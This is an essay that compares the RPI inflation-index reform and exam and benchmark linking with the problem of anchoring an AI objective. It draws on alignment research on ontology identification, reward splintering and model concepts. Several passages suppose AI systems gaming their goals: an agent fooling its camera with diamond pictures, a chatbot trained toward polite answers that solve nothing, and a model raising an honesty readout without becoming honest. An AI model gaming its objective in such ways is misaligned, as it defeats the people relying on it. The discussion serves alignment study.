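The error from the RPI's Carli formula grew in 2010 even though the formula stayed the same. Statisticians made a routine improvement to how they collected clothing prices, and the new data contained more of the variation that Carli exaggerates. As a result, the gap that the formula opened between the RPI and the newer Consumer Prices Index (CPI) grew from around 0.5 to around 0.9 percentage points a year. When other differences are included, annual RPI inflation is about one percentage point higher than inflation measured by CPIH, a version of the CPI that includes homeowners'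 housing costs. If that gap lasted for twenty years and CPIH inflation was 2 percent, a payment linked to the RPI would end up about 22 percent higher than one linked to CPIH.

In January 2013 the National Statistician, who heads the UK Statistics Authority, announced that the RPI's formula did not meet international standards but would stay. She wanted to preserve continuity for long-term contracts, especially index-linked gilts, the government bonds whose payments rise with the RPI. Metrologists made a similar choice when they limited changes to the kilogram's consensus value, but their limit only slows a correction instead of ruling it out. In March 2013 the authority removed the RPI's status as a National Statistic. It urged people to stop using the index, but the RPI was still widely used six years later.

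A House of Lords committee called the position untenable in 2019. It estimated that the flaws had given gilt holders about £1 billion a year in extra interest, while commuters and students lost because rail fares and student loans also followed the RPI. The authority then decided to bring the methods and data of CPIH into the RPI. The Chancellor of the Exchequer could veto the change until the last of certain old gilts matures in 2030, and did so.

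### The name, the formula or the cost of living

What the government had promised investors depended partly on when it issued their bonds:

- Gilts issued from 1981 until July 2002 gave holders the right to early repayment if a "fundamental change" in the RPI seriously harmed their interests.
- Gilts issued from July 2002 followed the RPI or any "subsequent index" that the Chancellor chose to continue its function. Some investors feared that a Chancellor could switch indices while the RPI still existed.
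- Gilts issued from September 2005 therefore allowed a replacement only if the RPI "ceases to be published".

The trustees of the BT, Marks and Spencer and Ford pension schemes sued over the reform. Their side estimated that it had cut the value of gilts maturing after 2030 by £90 billion to £100 billion. BT's scheme estimated that its own RPI-linked assets had lost £3.7 billion in value, while the value of the pensions it owed had fallen by only £2.8 billion.

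A link to the RPI could have promised at least three things: whatever index carries that name, the calculation in use when the investor bought the bond, or protection against the rising cost of living. The trustees' position was closest to the second. They argued that the law required the authority to publish *the* RPI, an index with a history going back to 1947, and that replacing it with CPIH under the old name would amount to ending it. If the court allowed the change, they wanted it to treat the RPI as no longer published, so that the clause in the newer gilts would apply. They also claimed that this clause protected the rate of return.

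Their concessions made this hard to sustain. They accepted that the authority could make fundamental changes to the RPI and could lawfully replace Carli with Jevons, which alone would remove about 0.7 points of the one-point gap. They even accepted that it could design an entirely new index and adopt it as the RPI. In Holgate's view, they could not then explain which feature of the index had to stay, or why borrowing an existing index was worse than inventing one.

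Holgate dismissed the claim in September 2022. He held that the RPI must be a proper measure of consumer price inflation, officially published under that name, so the authority could not publish an index of share prices and call it the RPI. But Parliament did not fix any formula, basket or rate of return. Because the index will still exist after 2030, the replacement clause will not apply. The court also held that the authority may consider only statistical quality and has no power to weigh bondholders' losses against gains to students and taxpayers.

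This settles what the authority may do, but not whether investors were treated fairly. The government chose the RPI in 1981 partly because people regarded it as a good measure of the cost of living. An investor who bought a gilt for protection against rising living costs loses nothing he was promised when an upward bias is removed. Fairness is harder to judge for someone who bought in 2014, because by then the flaw was public, the authority had just announced that the formula would stay, and the price of the gilt probably included the extra percentage point of interest. The Chancellor considered compensation and refused it.

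The reform also does not tie the two indices together permanently, so each later change to CPIH will require a decision on whether to change the RPI as well.

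## Can an AI objective be tied to something that does not change?

Gilt holders had tied their payments to an index whose formula a public authority could rewrite. The kilogram now depends on a constant that no authority can alter, and developers would like to give an AI objective similar support. The Planck constant can do this job for the kilogram because it meets four conditions:

- An accepted law links it to mass. Once h has a fixed value, every frequency corresponds to an energy, and by E = mc² every energy corresponds to a mass.
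- Unrelated methods can realise it. Kibble balances and silicon spheres have almost no sources of error in common.
- It does not respond to being used as a target. A merchant who would profit from a lighter kilogram can tamper with the scales but not with h.
- The old standard was precise enough to choose a matching number. Laboratories had measured h against the prototype to 1 part in 10⁸, so they could pick a value that left everybody's weights unchanged.

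A quantity does not determine the size of a unit just by being constant. The speed of light is as constant as the Planck constant, but fixing the speed of light does not by itself determine the mass of a kilogram.

### A goal stated in physical terms

*Ontology identification*, an article on the forum LessWrong, describes an imaginary agent with unlimited computing power that tries to make as much diamond as possible. The amount of diamond looks easy to define as the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms. If the programmers know about atoms but not about nuclei, a carbon atom in the agent's model is a basic object labeled 6, and the agent counts the 6s bound to four other 6s.

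Real carbon atoms have parts, so the agent's observations will eventually conflict with its model. If it can only consider worlds made of indivisible atoms, it cannot conclude that carbon contains protons. The simplest explanation left is that its camera is connected to a gigantic computer, built of indivisible atoms, that simulates nuclear and quantum physics. The agent would then try to make diamond in the imagined world outside that computer and would not count the carbon around it.

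Most people would expect the agent to decide that carbon is really any atom with six protons in its nucleus. The article calls this step "utility rebinding" and treats it as an open problem for which nobody has even a candidate formula. The new definition also has to settle questions that did not arise under the old one, such as which isotopes count. Carbon-14 has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon-12 but forms the same bonds. Carbon-13 makes up about 1.1 percent of natural carbon. If only carbon-12 counted, an atom and all four of its neighbours would have to be carbon-12 for the atom to count as diamond, and a natural diamond would contain about 5 percent less "diamond" (0.989⁵ ≈ 0.946).

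An agent could run into this problem without discovering new physics. It might find a more efficient way to represent molecules, in which nothing has the label 6.

Programmers could avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of the agent's sensor readings, which keep the same form when its model of physics changes. De Blanc points out that AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises a reward signal, works this way. But an agent whose goal is for its camera to show diamonds can put pictures of diamonds in front of the camera, so using the readings as a target can make them a poor measure of whether any diamonds are there.

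### Carrying a goal from one model to another

De Blanc's procedure for translating a goal shows how much choice a rebinding leaves. In the corridor example from the first section, an agent believes the corridor has four cells, then learns it has five. The agent can move left or right, and it sees only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither.

The procedure first writes both models as tables of probabilities. For each action, a table T gives the chance of moving from any cell to any other, and a table A gives what the agent sees in each cell. The old model's tables are T₀ and A₀, and the new model's are T₁ and A₁. The procedure then searches for a translation φ, which gives each new cell a probability distribution over the old cells, and a second translation φ⁻¹ from the old cells to the new ones.

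The models' predictions determine which translation is best. Starting from a new cell, one can translate it into the old model, apply an action there and translate the result back. This should give the same outcome as the new model, so T₁ should be close to φ⁻¹T₀φ. What the agent sees should match too, so A₁ should be close to A₀φ. If the new model is certain of an outcome and the translation gives it probability p, the mismatch is −ln p. De Blanc adds up these mismatches, along with those that result from exchanging the old and new models, and has a program adjust φ and φ⁻¹ until the total stops falling. The best of ten runs gave this φ:

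| | New cell 1 | New cell 2 | New cell 3 | New cell 4 | New cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old cell 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old cell 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last step carries over the utility function U, which gives each old cell a value. A new cell's utility is the average of the old utilities, weighted by its column in the table:

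new utility of cell s = Σ φ(old cell, s) × U(old cell)

The agent's goal was to stand at the right-hand end, so U is 1 for old cell 4 and 0 for the rest. The new utilities are then 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, as they should be.

The translation itself works less well than this suggests. In the new model, moving right from cell 2 always leads to cell 3. In the translation, new cell 2 becomes old cell 2, the move leads to old cell 3, and φ⁻¹ turns that into new cell 3 with probability 0.283 and new cell 4 with probability 0.715. De Blanc observes that translating there and back nearly recovers the initial information, but a round trip from the middle cell returns to that cell only 28 percent of the time.

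Several choices in the procedure are arbitrary. The program stopped at different answers from different random starting points. A different measure of mismatch, or more weight on what the agent sees, could favour a different translation. A more serious problem is that the procedure matches predictions without considering why the programmer chose the goal. Suppose the goal had been old cell 3, which is one step from the right-hand end and two steps from the left-hand end. In the longer corridor, the first description fits cell 4 and the second fits cell 3. The table gives cell 4 a utility of 1 and cell 3 a utility of 0.496, so the translation favours the first description regardless of which one the programmer had in mind.

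Diamond meets the four conditions fairly well. Accepted physics links it to protons and electrons, and chemists can identify it by unrelated methods, such as X-ray diffraction and thermal conductivity tests. An agent's pursuit of diamond does not change the laws of bonding, although the agent's sensors can be fooled. The old concept of carbon was precise enough for nearly all natural diamonds, but its remaining ambiguity could matter if an agent can produce unusual isotopes.

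A formal goal, such as proving a given theorem, is even better, because the rules of logic do not change and independent programs can check the proof. But a company that wants a useful chatbot has no physical law linking usefulness to atoms and no formal definition of usefulness.

### A frozen reward model

The company could instead keep one reward model as its permanent standard of usefulness. The model would be an artefact standard like the prototype kilogram, but it would not collect dirt or wear down, because anyone can copy a digital file exactly and check that no bit has changed. If the company defined a useful answer as one the model scores highly, the model's scores could never be wrong, just as the prototype's mass was always exactly one kilogram.

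What the company wants, however, is useful answers, and only the training data connect the scores to usefulness. Suppose that every answer in the data that solved the customer's problem was also polite, and every answer that failed was curt. Give each answer a 1 or a 0 for solving the problem and another for politeness. Then the formula

score = w × solved + (1 − w) × polite

fits the data perfectly for any w between 0 and 1. If the reward model happens to have learned w = 0.3, a polite answer that solves nothing scores 0.7, and a curt one that solves the problem scores 0.3. Freezing the model keeps w at 0.3 for ever, but nothing in the data makes that the right value.

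*Reward splintering for AI design* makes a similar point about happiness, which it treats as a label for a group of correlated features. Genuine smiles and survey answers of "I am happy" are good indicators of happiness today. But someone with frozen face muscles can be happy without smiling, and a simple program can print "I am happy" for ever.

Training a chatbot against the frozen reward model would make polite answers that solve nothing more common, because they are easy to produce and can still score well. The training would leave the reward model's weights unchanged but alter how its scores relate to usefulness.

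A second reward model trained on the same data would be a poor check on the first. It could learn a different w and still agree with the first on every answer in the archive. If both had learned to reward politeness, they would also agree on new answers, but their agreement would be as uninformative as that between BIPM's worn working standards.

The company could freeze the dataset and train a new reward model on it whenever the technology improved. The data would then serve as the definition, but a model with any value of w would satisfy it equally well. *Implications of automated ontology identification* raises a relevant question. If a method could learn a human concept from a finite, narrow set of factual answers, and this required an understanding of human values, where would the information about those values have come from? One reply is that it came from assuming that the concept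 has a true boundary. In the example, that means assuming that a correct w exists, which does not determine its value.

Asking the raters may not determine w either. Their judgements are much less precise than weighings against the prototype, and two people may disagree about whether a polite but unhelpful answer is good at all.

### Human judgement at a date or under stated conditions

An objective could refer to the people whose judgement a reward model imitates. For example, the company could define a useful answer as one that its customers of 2026 would have called useful. This resembles the 1956 definition of the second, which referred to the year 1900. Later pressure cannot change what customers thought in 2026, although somebody could falsify the records.

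Astronomers could use the laws of motion to relate the year 1900 to positions of the Moon they observed later. No comparable theory can establish what customers in 2026 would have thought of a product that did not yet exist.

Some proposals therefore specify the conditions of judgement instead of the date. *Indirect decision theory*, an article on Arbital, a website that explained mathematics and AI safety, defines the utility of a possible world as how good the article's author would judge that world to be after an idealised process of reflection. *A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) tries to state such a definition exactly. "Indirect normativity" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for specifying a goal through the process that would choose it.

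*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* summarises the proposal as combining a mathematical model of one human brain with an environment in which that brain would spend centuries reflecting on what is good. The AI's utility function is whatever the brain comes up with. The definition is exact even if nobody runs the simulation, just as the number of primes below 2 to the power of 2¹⁰⁰ has an exact value although nobody can calculate it. The AI would have to estimate the brain's answer as well as it could.

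Christiano presented this as the first precise goal he knew of that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences, not as an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI. The goal is stable because the answer is a mathematical fact once someone has fixed the brain model and the environment. But no accepted law connects that answer to anything the AI could measure today. Two teams could check each other by modelling the brain in different ways, but neither could do the work yet.

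Choosing the conditions of reflection is also difficult. *Normative extrapolated volition* describes a version by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, which extrapolates what people would decide if, among other things, they had heard more arguments and knew themselves better. Someone who wants revenge on a rival family might give it up after a long talk about what revenge does to civilisations. Someone who wants to ban green shoes might reconsider after discovering how much bitterness lay behind the idea. But a comment on *25 min talk on metaethical AI with questions from Stuart* raises the case of people whose social surroundings make them want to stop further reflection from changing their moral views. A definition that idealises their judgement anyway overrides that wish.

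*On the limits of idealized values* identifies circularity and indeterminacy among the problems with this approach. People already need some values to decide what counts as good reflection, and different reasonable procedures could lead the same person to different conclusions. The essay concludes that people can choose to treat the results of such procedures as authoritative, but that idealisation does not provide a privileged standard. Metrologists could choose the value of h to match the prototype kilogram, but there is no comparable reference for choosing the conditions of reflection.

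A person who reflects for centuries may also come to describe the world differently. In Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*, Yudkowsky imagines people who value warmth for its own sake and then learn that heat is the disordered motion of particles. They could conclude that warmth does not exist and stop caring about it, or keep valuing it under the new description. He recommends the second response as a default, so that if X turns out to consist of Y, people feel about Y as they felt about X.

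This is a recommendation about values and does not follow from the physics. Yudkowsky acknowledges that an agent that lost all interest in warmth would be just as consistent. The default is also less helpful when X turns out to be two things. If people had valued the heat of chilli peppers and the heat of a fireplace as the same "warmth", they would have to decide whether to value both, much as physicists had to refine Newton's term "mass", which Field found referred partly to each of two quantities.

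Asking people directly does not fully avoid the ontology problem, because the AI still has to know which parts of the world are people. *Ontology identification* describes a hypothetical agent whose goal defines its programmers as made of carbon atoms, but the agent can find only quantum fields.

### A concept inside the model

To pursue usefulness or happiness, an AI system needs a corresponding concept in its model of the world. Developers could try to find that concept and tie the objective to it directly.

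John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, explains in *The Pointers Problem* why it is hard to say what an AI objective should be tied to. People care mostly about things they infer rather than sense directly, such as trees or the feelings of strangers. Statisticians call these *latent variables*. People also want these things to actually be a certain way, not just seem that way. Suppose an AI shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. If mass killings lower a world's rank only when they appear in the news, the AI may conclude that people prefer worlds in which the killings go unreported.

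To avoid this mistake, the AI must identify what in the world, or in its own model, corresponds to the variables in the person's model. Wentworth calls finding this correspondence the pointers problem. Sometimes nothing corresponds, as when someone wants ghosts to be happy. An AI that adopted that person's model could represent the ghosts but might predict the world badly, while a better model would have no counterpart for them.

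Wentworth is more hopeful about trees. They form a pattern that recurs in many places, and an observer can learn about other trees by examining one, so even an alien with a very different model of the world would have reason to notice the pattern. His *natural abstraction hypothesis* holds that the same is true of many everyday concepts, because they summarise information that would be useful to a wide range of minds. If the hypothesis were true of the concepts in an AI objective, developers would have something like an invariant, and separately trained models could serve as independent ways of realising it. But it is more plausible for trees than for happiness, which may depend on distinctions that matter mainly to humans.

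Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, studies what happens when a finer model replaces a coarser one. A simple model of gases uses only pressure, volume, temperature and amount, while a better one also distinguishes nitrogen from oxygen. A goal that mentions "a litre of gas" then has several possible versions. At a minimum, Armstrong requires the new goal to agree with the old one wherever the old model applied, but many goals can satisfy this, as with the different values of w in the chatbot example. He calls it *model splintering* when simple, natural versions of the goal disagree about new cases.

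This gives an AI system a way to detect some changes of meaning. It could keep several versions of its goal, and act cautiously or ask people when those versions conflict. The method will miss a change if all the versions are wrong in the same way. Armstrong's later work on "concept extrapolation" concerns how to extend a concept sensibly to new situations and whether there is only one way to do so. He discusses it in an interview in episode 18 of AXRP (2022).

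### Do different models share concepts?

In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic representation hypothesis*, which holds that models converge on a shared representation of reality as they improve, even if they train on different data. A model represents each word or picture as a long list of numbers, which researchers treat as a position in space. Two models' numbers are not directly comparable, so researchers compare how each model arranges the same items.

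One method counts how many of each item's *k* nearest neighbours are the same in both models. Suppose two models place "honest", "frank", "polite" and "tactful" close together and far from all other words. In the first model, "honest" is closest to "frank" and "polite" to "tactful". In the second, "honest" is closest to "polite" and "frank" to "tactful". For these four words, all the neighbours match when k = 3, but none match when k = 1. An objective tied to honesty would depend on the finer comparison.

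Real models show a similar difference between coarse and fine comparisons. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) finds that the representations of various openly available language models are strongly similar in overall arrangement but less similar in local details. It also notes that randomly chosen sentences differ mostly in topic, so they are a weak test of whether models share finer distinctions.

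*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) compares four models. Three predict each word from the words before it, while the fourth, FLAN-T5, has an encoder that reads text in both directions. The first three were more similar to one another than to FLAN-T5 on CKA, a measure that compares two models' complete tables of similarities between items. Counting shared neighbours did not show this division. Concepts from related topics formed clear clusters in three of the four models, but synonyms that did not look alike did so only in Mistral.

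The paper suggests that, for most of these models, the agreement reflects which words occur together in training text more than a deeper shared meaning, though it leaves the question open. "Doctor" and "hospital" often occur together, but an objective about doctors should not count hospitals. If the models learn from much the same text, they are not unrelated methods, and their agreement has the same weakness as the agreement between the silicon spheres, which all relied on one measurement of the spacing between atoms.

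Models trained only on pictures are more independent of models trained only on text. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) finds that more capable language models still agree better with vision models, provided the captions used to compare them are clean and informative. The agreement can exceed that of models trained to connect images and text, but it remains well below the agreement between models of the same kind. Some shortfall is expected because a caption leaves out much of what is in a picture. The study also confirms that similarity scores need baselines, because a model's depth and width can affect them.

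The trend also depends on the choice of measure. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that Huh and colleagues themselves found only a very weak trend with CKA, even among models of the same kind, and that researchers have not agreed on what the models are supposed to be converging to. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) looks for the common structure in the directions from one item to another instead of in the items' positions or similarities.

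Even a perfect similarity score between two models would not let a developer transfer an objective unchanged. Suppose one model records honesty along a horizontal axis and politeness along a vertical one, and a second model has the same arrangement rotated a quarter turn clockwise. All distances between items are the same in both. But suppose a *readout*, a formula that extracts a concept from a model's numbers, uses only the horizontal position. It would measure honesty in the first model and politeness in the second.

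*A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) reserves "alignment" for cases where a readout works in a new setting without refitting. This often happens between languages within one multilingual model, where training on a task in one language improves performance in others. A readout may not work in a separately trained model. Developers would first need a set of examples shared by both models, a kind of overlap, to work out how the second model's representation space is rotated relative to the first's.

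Evidence for one form of convergence is therefore not evidence for all of them. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) separates several claims, listed in the first four rows below. The last row gives the claim that matters most to a company that retrains its chatbot.

| Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Models share some structure | They agree no more than baselines of the same depth and width |
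| The shared structure is growing | Newer, more capable models agree no more than older ones on the same clean data |
| It represents the world accurately | Models agree but make the same mistakes |
| It represents the fundamental structure of reality | The agreement disappears when models learn from unrelated data |
| A concept stays the same from one version of a model to the next | A readout from the old version, refitted on ordinary examples, fails on unusual ones in the new version |

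For honesty, the unusual examples should include polite lies and blunt truths. Ordinary conversations would be a poor test because honesty and politeness usually occur together in them.

The experiments support the first claim and, with careful measurement, the second. This is some evidence for natural abstractions, but it is far from an accepted law linking a model's numbers to a human concept. Using a concept inside a model as a training target can also change it. If a company trained its chatbot to raise an honesty readout, the chatbot could learn to produce numbers that raise the readout without becoming more honest. People may also lack a concept of honesty precise enough to choose between two readouts that differ on tactful omissions.

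### A stable referent can be the wrong one

If one of these candidates met all four conditions, the objective would keep its referent, but the people who chose that referent might have chosen badly. An AI told in 1800 to protect "persons", as slave owners then understood the word, could have kept the same referent ever since and would still leave out the people they enslaved. A frozen dataset of slave owners' judgements would have the same fault, as would an accurately located copy of their concept.

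A change of ontology can raise such questions even when nobody meant to change their values. *Ontology identification* compares carbon-14 with chimpanzees, which have brains built much like human ones but with smaller frontal cortexes, and cannot use recursive language. Chimpanzees do not count as people if a person is defined as a whole human being. If the definition instead refers to parts of the brain and the abilities they support, someone has to decide which of these are enough, and better measurements of chimpanzee brains would not settle that. The decision determines how much an AI should care about chimpanzees.

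Metrologists could treat any change in the size of the kilogram as an error, because there was no ethical reason to change it. People who write an AI objective sometimes want its meaning to change. They would probably want "person" to cover somebody it had wrongly excluded, but they might not want the meaning of "layoff" to change in the middle of a statistical series. Tying the objective to an invariant would prevent both the correction to "person" and the shift in "layoff".

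## Replacing the model, judge or instructions that define an AI objective

No physical constant defines usefulness the way the Planck constant defines the kilogram, so a company that replaces its chatbot's judge or reward model has to measure how much difference the replacement makes. Statistical offices do this by counting some months or firms under both the old and new methods. School examiners have a problem more like the company's, because they need new questions every year, since pupils remember the old ones, but still want to compare results between years.

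### Linking two tests through shared questions

Examiners commonly use *item response theory*, which gives each pupil an ability θ and each question, or item, a difficulty b. In its simplest form, the chance of a right answer is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

A pupil whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50 percent chance of answering correctly. One more unit of ability raises this to 73 percent, and two units to 88 percent. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018) applies a fuller version of this model, with AI systems as the pupils and tasks such as video games as the questions. This version adds two numbers for each task, one for how sharply the chance of success rises with ability and one for the chance of succeeding by guessing.

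The formula contains only the difference between θ and b, so the scale has no natural zero. Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions the same. Examiners often put zero at the average ability of the people who took the test, which means that zero stands for a different ability each year. *Anchor items*, questions they keep unchanged in both tests, show how far apart the two zeros are:

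| Anchor item | Difficulty on last year's scale | Difficulty on this year's scale | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.0 | −1.6 | −0.6 |
| B | 0.0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| C | 1.0 | 0.3 | −0.7 |

The anchor questions are the same as last year's, so if they look 0.6 units easier on average, this year's pupils are 0.6 units better. Examiners add 0.6 to everything on this year's scale. They can then say that an average pupil has a 65 percent chance of answering item B correctly, compared with 50 percent last year. The same addition puts this year's new questions on the old scale, so some can serve as anchors next year.

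### The American reading scores of 1986

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) tests samples of American pupils. Its staff compiled the results of the 1986 reading test in 1987. *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly* (Beaton, Ferris and colleagues, 1988) reports that scores had fallen substantially since 1984 among 9- and 17-year-olds but improved slightly among 13-year-olds. It was hard to see how schooling could have become so much worse in two years for the youngest and oldest pupils but not for those in between.

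NAEP's 1986 test reused questions from 1984, but other features of the test had changed. *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design* (Rothman, 1988) reports the findings of an expert panel, which noted that pupils took the 1986 test 22 days earlier and had to answer more questions about their background. The gap between strong and weak readers had also widened, which suggested that the changes had mainly hurt the weaker ones. The panel thought the 1984 results might have been too high as well, because school reforms could have caused more weak pupils to drop out before the test. One member, the reading researcher Jeanne Chall, argued instead that the fall in scores was real and that schools had caused it, for example by teaching less phonics. The panel's chairman, Edward Haertel, replied that curricula do not change that fast.

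An experiment helped to separate these explanations. *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts* (Rothman, 1988) reported a plan to use both the 1984 and 1986 versions of the test in 1988. The gap between the scores in this parallel run would show how much of the fall came from the change of test.

*The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment* (Zwick, Beaton and colleagues, 1990) found that reading had declined slightly at all three ages by 1986 and returned to its 1984 level by 1988, according to Rothman (1990) in *'Anomaly' in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed*. The steep fall in the original 1986 results probably came from asking the old questions in a different context. The analysts admitted that they did not fully understand the results, and NAEP left 1986 out of its published trend. Education Week (1990) reports that the published trend for 17-year-olds shows an improvement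 from 1984 to 1988. Including the original 1986 figure would have shown a steep fall and a recovery instead.

The anchors failed because the item model assumes that a pupil's chance of answering correctly depends only on ability and on the question itself. NAEP's *Context Effects* explains that a question's position in the booklet, the surrounding questions and the time allowed should therefore make no difference. In practice they always make some. The resulting errors may not matter when comparing very different pupils, but they can be unacceptably large when trying to detect a small change over time. The psychometrician David Andrich, in *Does Item Order or Context Matter?*, says this must be checked empirically for every new set of questions and people.

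The 1990 analysis recommended, "When measuring change, do not change the measure." It also advised NAEP to use new questions for long-term trends only after they had appeared in two consecutive assessments. *NAEP 1994 Trends in Academic Progress* (Campbell, 1996) describes how NAEP kept a separate test for long-term trends alongside a main test that followed current teaching. The two used different questions, so their results were not directly comparable.

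### Models as anchors

AI researchers measure a model's ability with *benchmarks*, fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. New models soon get nearly everything right, so researchers keep writing harder benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Ho and colleagues, describes the method behind the Capabilities Index of Epoch AI, a research organisation. The method applies the logistic formula to whole benchmarks, giving each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope. Models that have taken several benchmarks link those benchmarks on a common scale.

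Suppose the slopes are all 1. An old model scores 50 percent on an easy benchmark, so its capability equals that benchmark's difficulty. A newer model scores 88 percent on the easy benchmark and 27 percent on a hard one. Its capability is 2 units above the easy benchmark's difficulty and 1 unit below the hard one's, so the hard benchmark is 3 units harder. If the latest model scores 50 percent on the hard benchmark, it is 3 units more capable than the old model, although the two were never tested on the same benchmark.

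Ho and colleagues used average scores because results for individual questions are often unavailable. Their method therefore cannot detect when a few questions in a benchmark have become unusually easy. Its results also depend on how questions are grouped into benchmarks. If somebody split a benchmark into two similar halves, the same questions and answers would count for roughly twice as much.

*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) recommends item response theory for AI but warns that some benchmarks also violate the assumption that tasks are independent. Researchers learn less about a model from twenty variations on one programming problem, for example, than from twenty unrelated problems.

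### METR's time horizons

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, expresses ability in human working time. A model's *50 percent time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that the model completes half the time. In an analysis of its own assumptions, METR (2026) gives the formula

P = 1 / (1 + e^−β(ln h − ln t))

where t is the human time for the task, h is the model's horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. This is the item model again, with ln h as the ability and ln t as the difficulty. METR gets the difficulties from people instead of estimating them from the models' results, so its scale has a fixed unit, the minute. Those times are rough, however. METR reckons that 80 percent of its estimated task lengths are within a factor of four of the true ones.

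In January 2026 METR replaced its set of tasks. METR (2026) reports that it added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, which increased the total from 170 to 228. Only 102 tasks stayed exactly the same. The horizons, in minutes, changed by very different amounts:

| Model | Old tasks | New tasks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
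| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

METR retested 14 of its 33 models. Some of the others were no longer available. If METR had instead tested only Claude Opus 4.5 on both sets and multiplied every old figure by 320/289, GPT-4's horizon would have been 9.4 minutes, more than twice the measured value.

The new tasks lowered the older models' horizons and raised the newer ones', so progress looked faster. The horizon's doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. A commentary titled *METR Time Horizons* treats faster progress as the most relevant news in the update. METR suggests that the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulties and so measure a slightly different quantity. For the three oldest models, METR kept the old figures and joined them to the new ones without adjustment. The new tasks lowered the horizons of two GPT-4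 versions by 35 and 57 percent. If they would also have lowered the horizon of GPT-3.5, one of the three oldest models, the combined series understates the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

METR changed its testing software at the same time, and measured that effect separately by testing some models in all four combinations. These are the results for o3, in minutes:

| | Old software | New software |
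|---|---|---|
| Old tasks | 94 | 78 |
| New tasks | 116 | 119 |

The new software lowered the horizon by 16 minutes on the old tasks and raised it by 3 minutes on the new ones. These estimates are very uncertain, so the difference may be due to chance, but a single correction for the software would not have fitted both sets of tasks.

In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure, which had penalised steep curves and so made every curve too shallow. For a model that succeeds on 80 percent of two-hour tasks, the curve reaches 50 percent at 8 hours if the slope β is 1. If β is 0.9, it reaches 50 percent at 9.3 hours, because a shallower curve falls more slowly. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent but affected earlier models less. METR had kept the results of every run, so it could recalculate the horizons without testing any model again.

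Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, based on METR data accessed in October 2026, gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of about 4.9 hours. The model's figure has therefore gone from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes and almost back again, by coincidence. Comparing the January figure of 5 hours 20 minutes with the current 12 hours for the model's successor, Claude Opus 4.6, would mix vintages and give growth of 125 percent instead of about 145. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* makes this mistake easier to avoid by keeping the original series beside the current one and listing the March correction in a dated log.

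### A splice that fails

The company Artificial Analysis combines several benchmarks into an Intelligence Index. It changed the index twice in early September 2026, just as OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra. In the first change, Artificial Analysis (2026) added two tests of office work, dropped a science test that had become too easy, and doubled the weight of tests with private questions or answers to 40 percent. The second change, version 4.3, replaced two more tests.

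Willison quotes the company's original score for Astra, 61. The other old scores come from Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026), about a model from Meta. On version 4.3 Astra scored 53, so a ratio splice through that one model multiplies every old score by 53/61:

| Model | Old score | Predicted by the splice | Actual new score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 66 | 57.3 | 53 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63 | 54.7 | 51 |
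| Claude Fable 5 | 62 | 53.9 | 50 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 62 | 53.9 | 48 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 61 | 53.0 | 53 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61 | 53.0 | 47 |

The prediction for Muse Spark 1.3 is almost 6 points too high. Subtracting Astra's drop of 8 points gives 54, which is no better. Astra was a bad anchor because the other models fell by 12 to 14 points. Subtracting the average fall of the five models other than Muse Spark, 11.8 points, gives 50.2 and reduces the error to about 2 points.

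But more anchors would not solve the whole problem. Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol both had 61 on the old scale but have 53 and 47 on the new one, and no formula can convert 61 into both. The new tests give more weight to things that Astra does better. For example, Astra scored 59 percent on a harder test of command-line work and Sol scored 40 percent. That test has a weight of 10 percent, so it accounts for almost 2 points of the 6-point gap between them.

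Scores from before and after an August update had been much easier to link. The update mainly improved the grading of existing tests, and Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a slight rise in scores. In July, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 benchmarks across Intelligence, Speed and Cost* (2026) had listed scores of 59 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60 for Claude Fable 5. By September both had gained 2 points, so adding one model's gain to the other's old score would have given the other's new score.

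Press readers see only the headline figure. VentureBeat reported that the best score was 73 before an earlier overhaul and at most 50 after it. The best score then rose to 66 before falling to 53, so a chart of the published scores would make AI appear to become less capable twice in one year. Comparisons between models can also change. Astra was level with GPT-5.6 Sol when Astra was released, but six days later Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) put it 6 points ahead of Sol without mentioning the earlier score. Raschka shows one simple precaution, storing the date and index version with every copied score.

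### How much judges change

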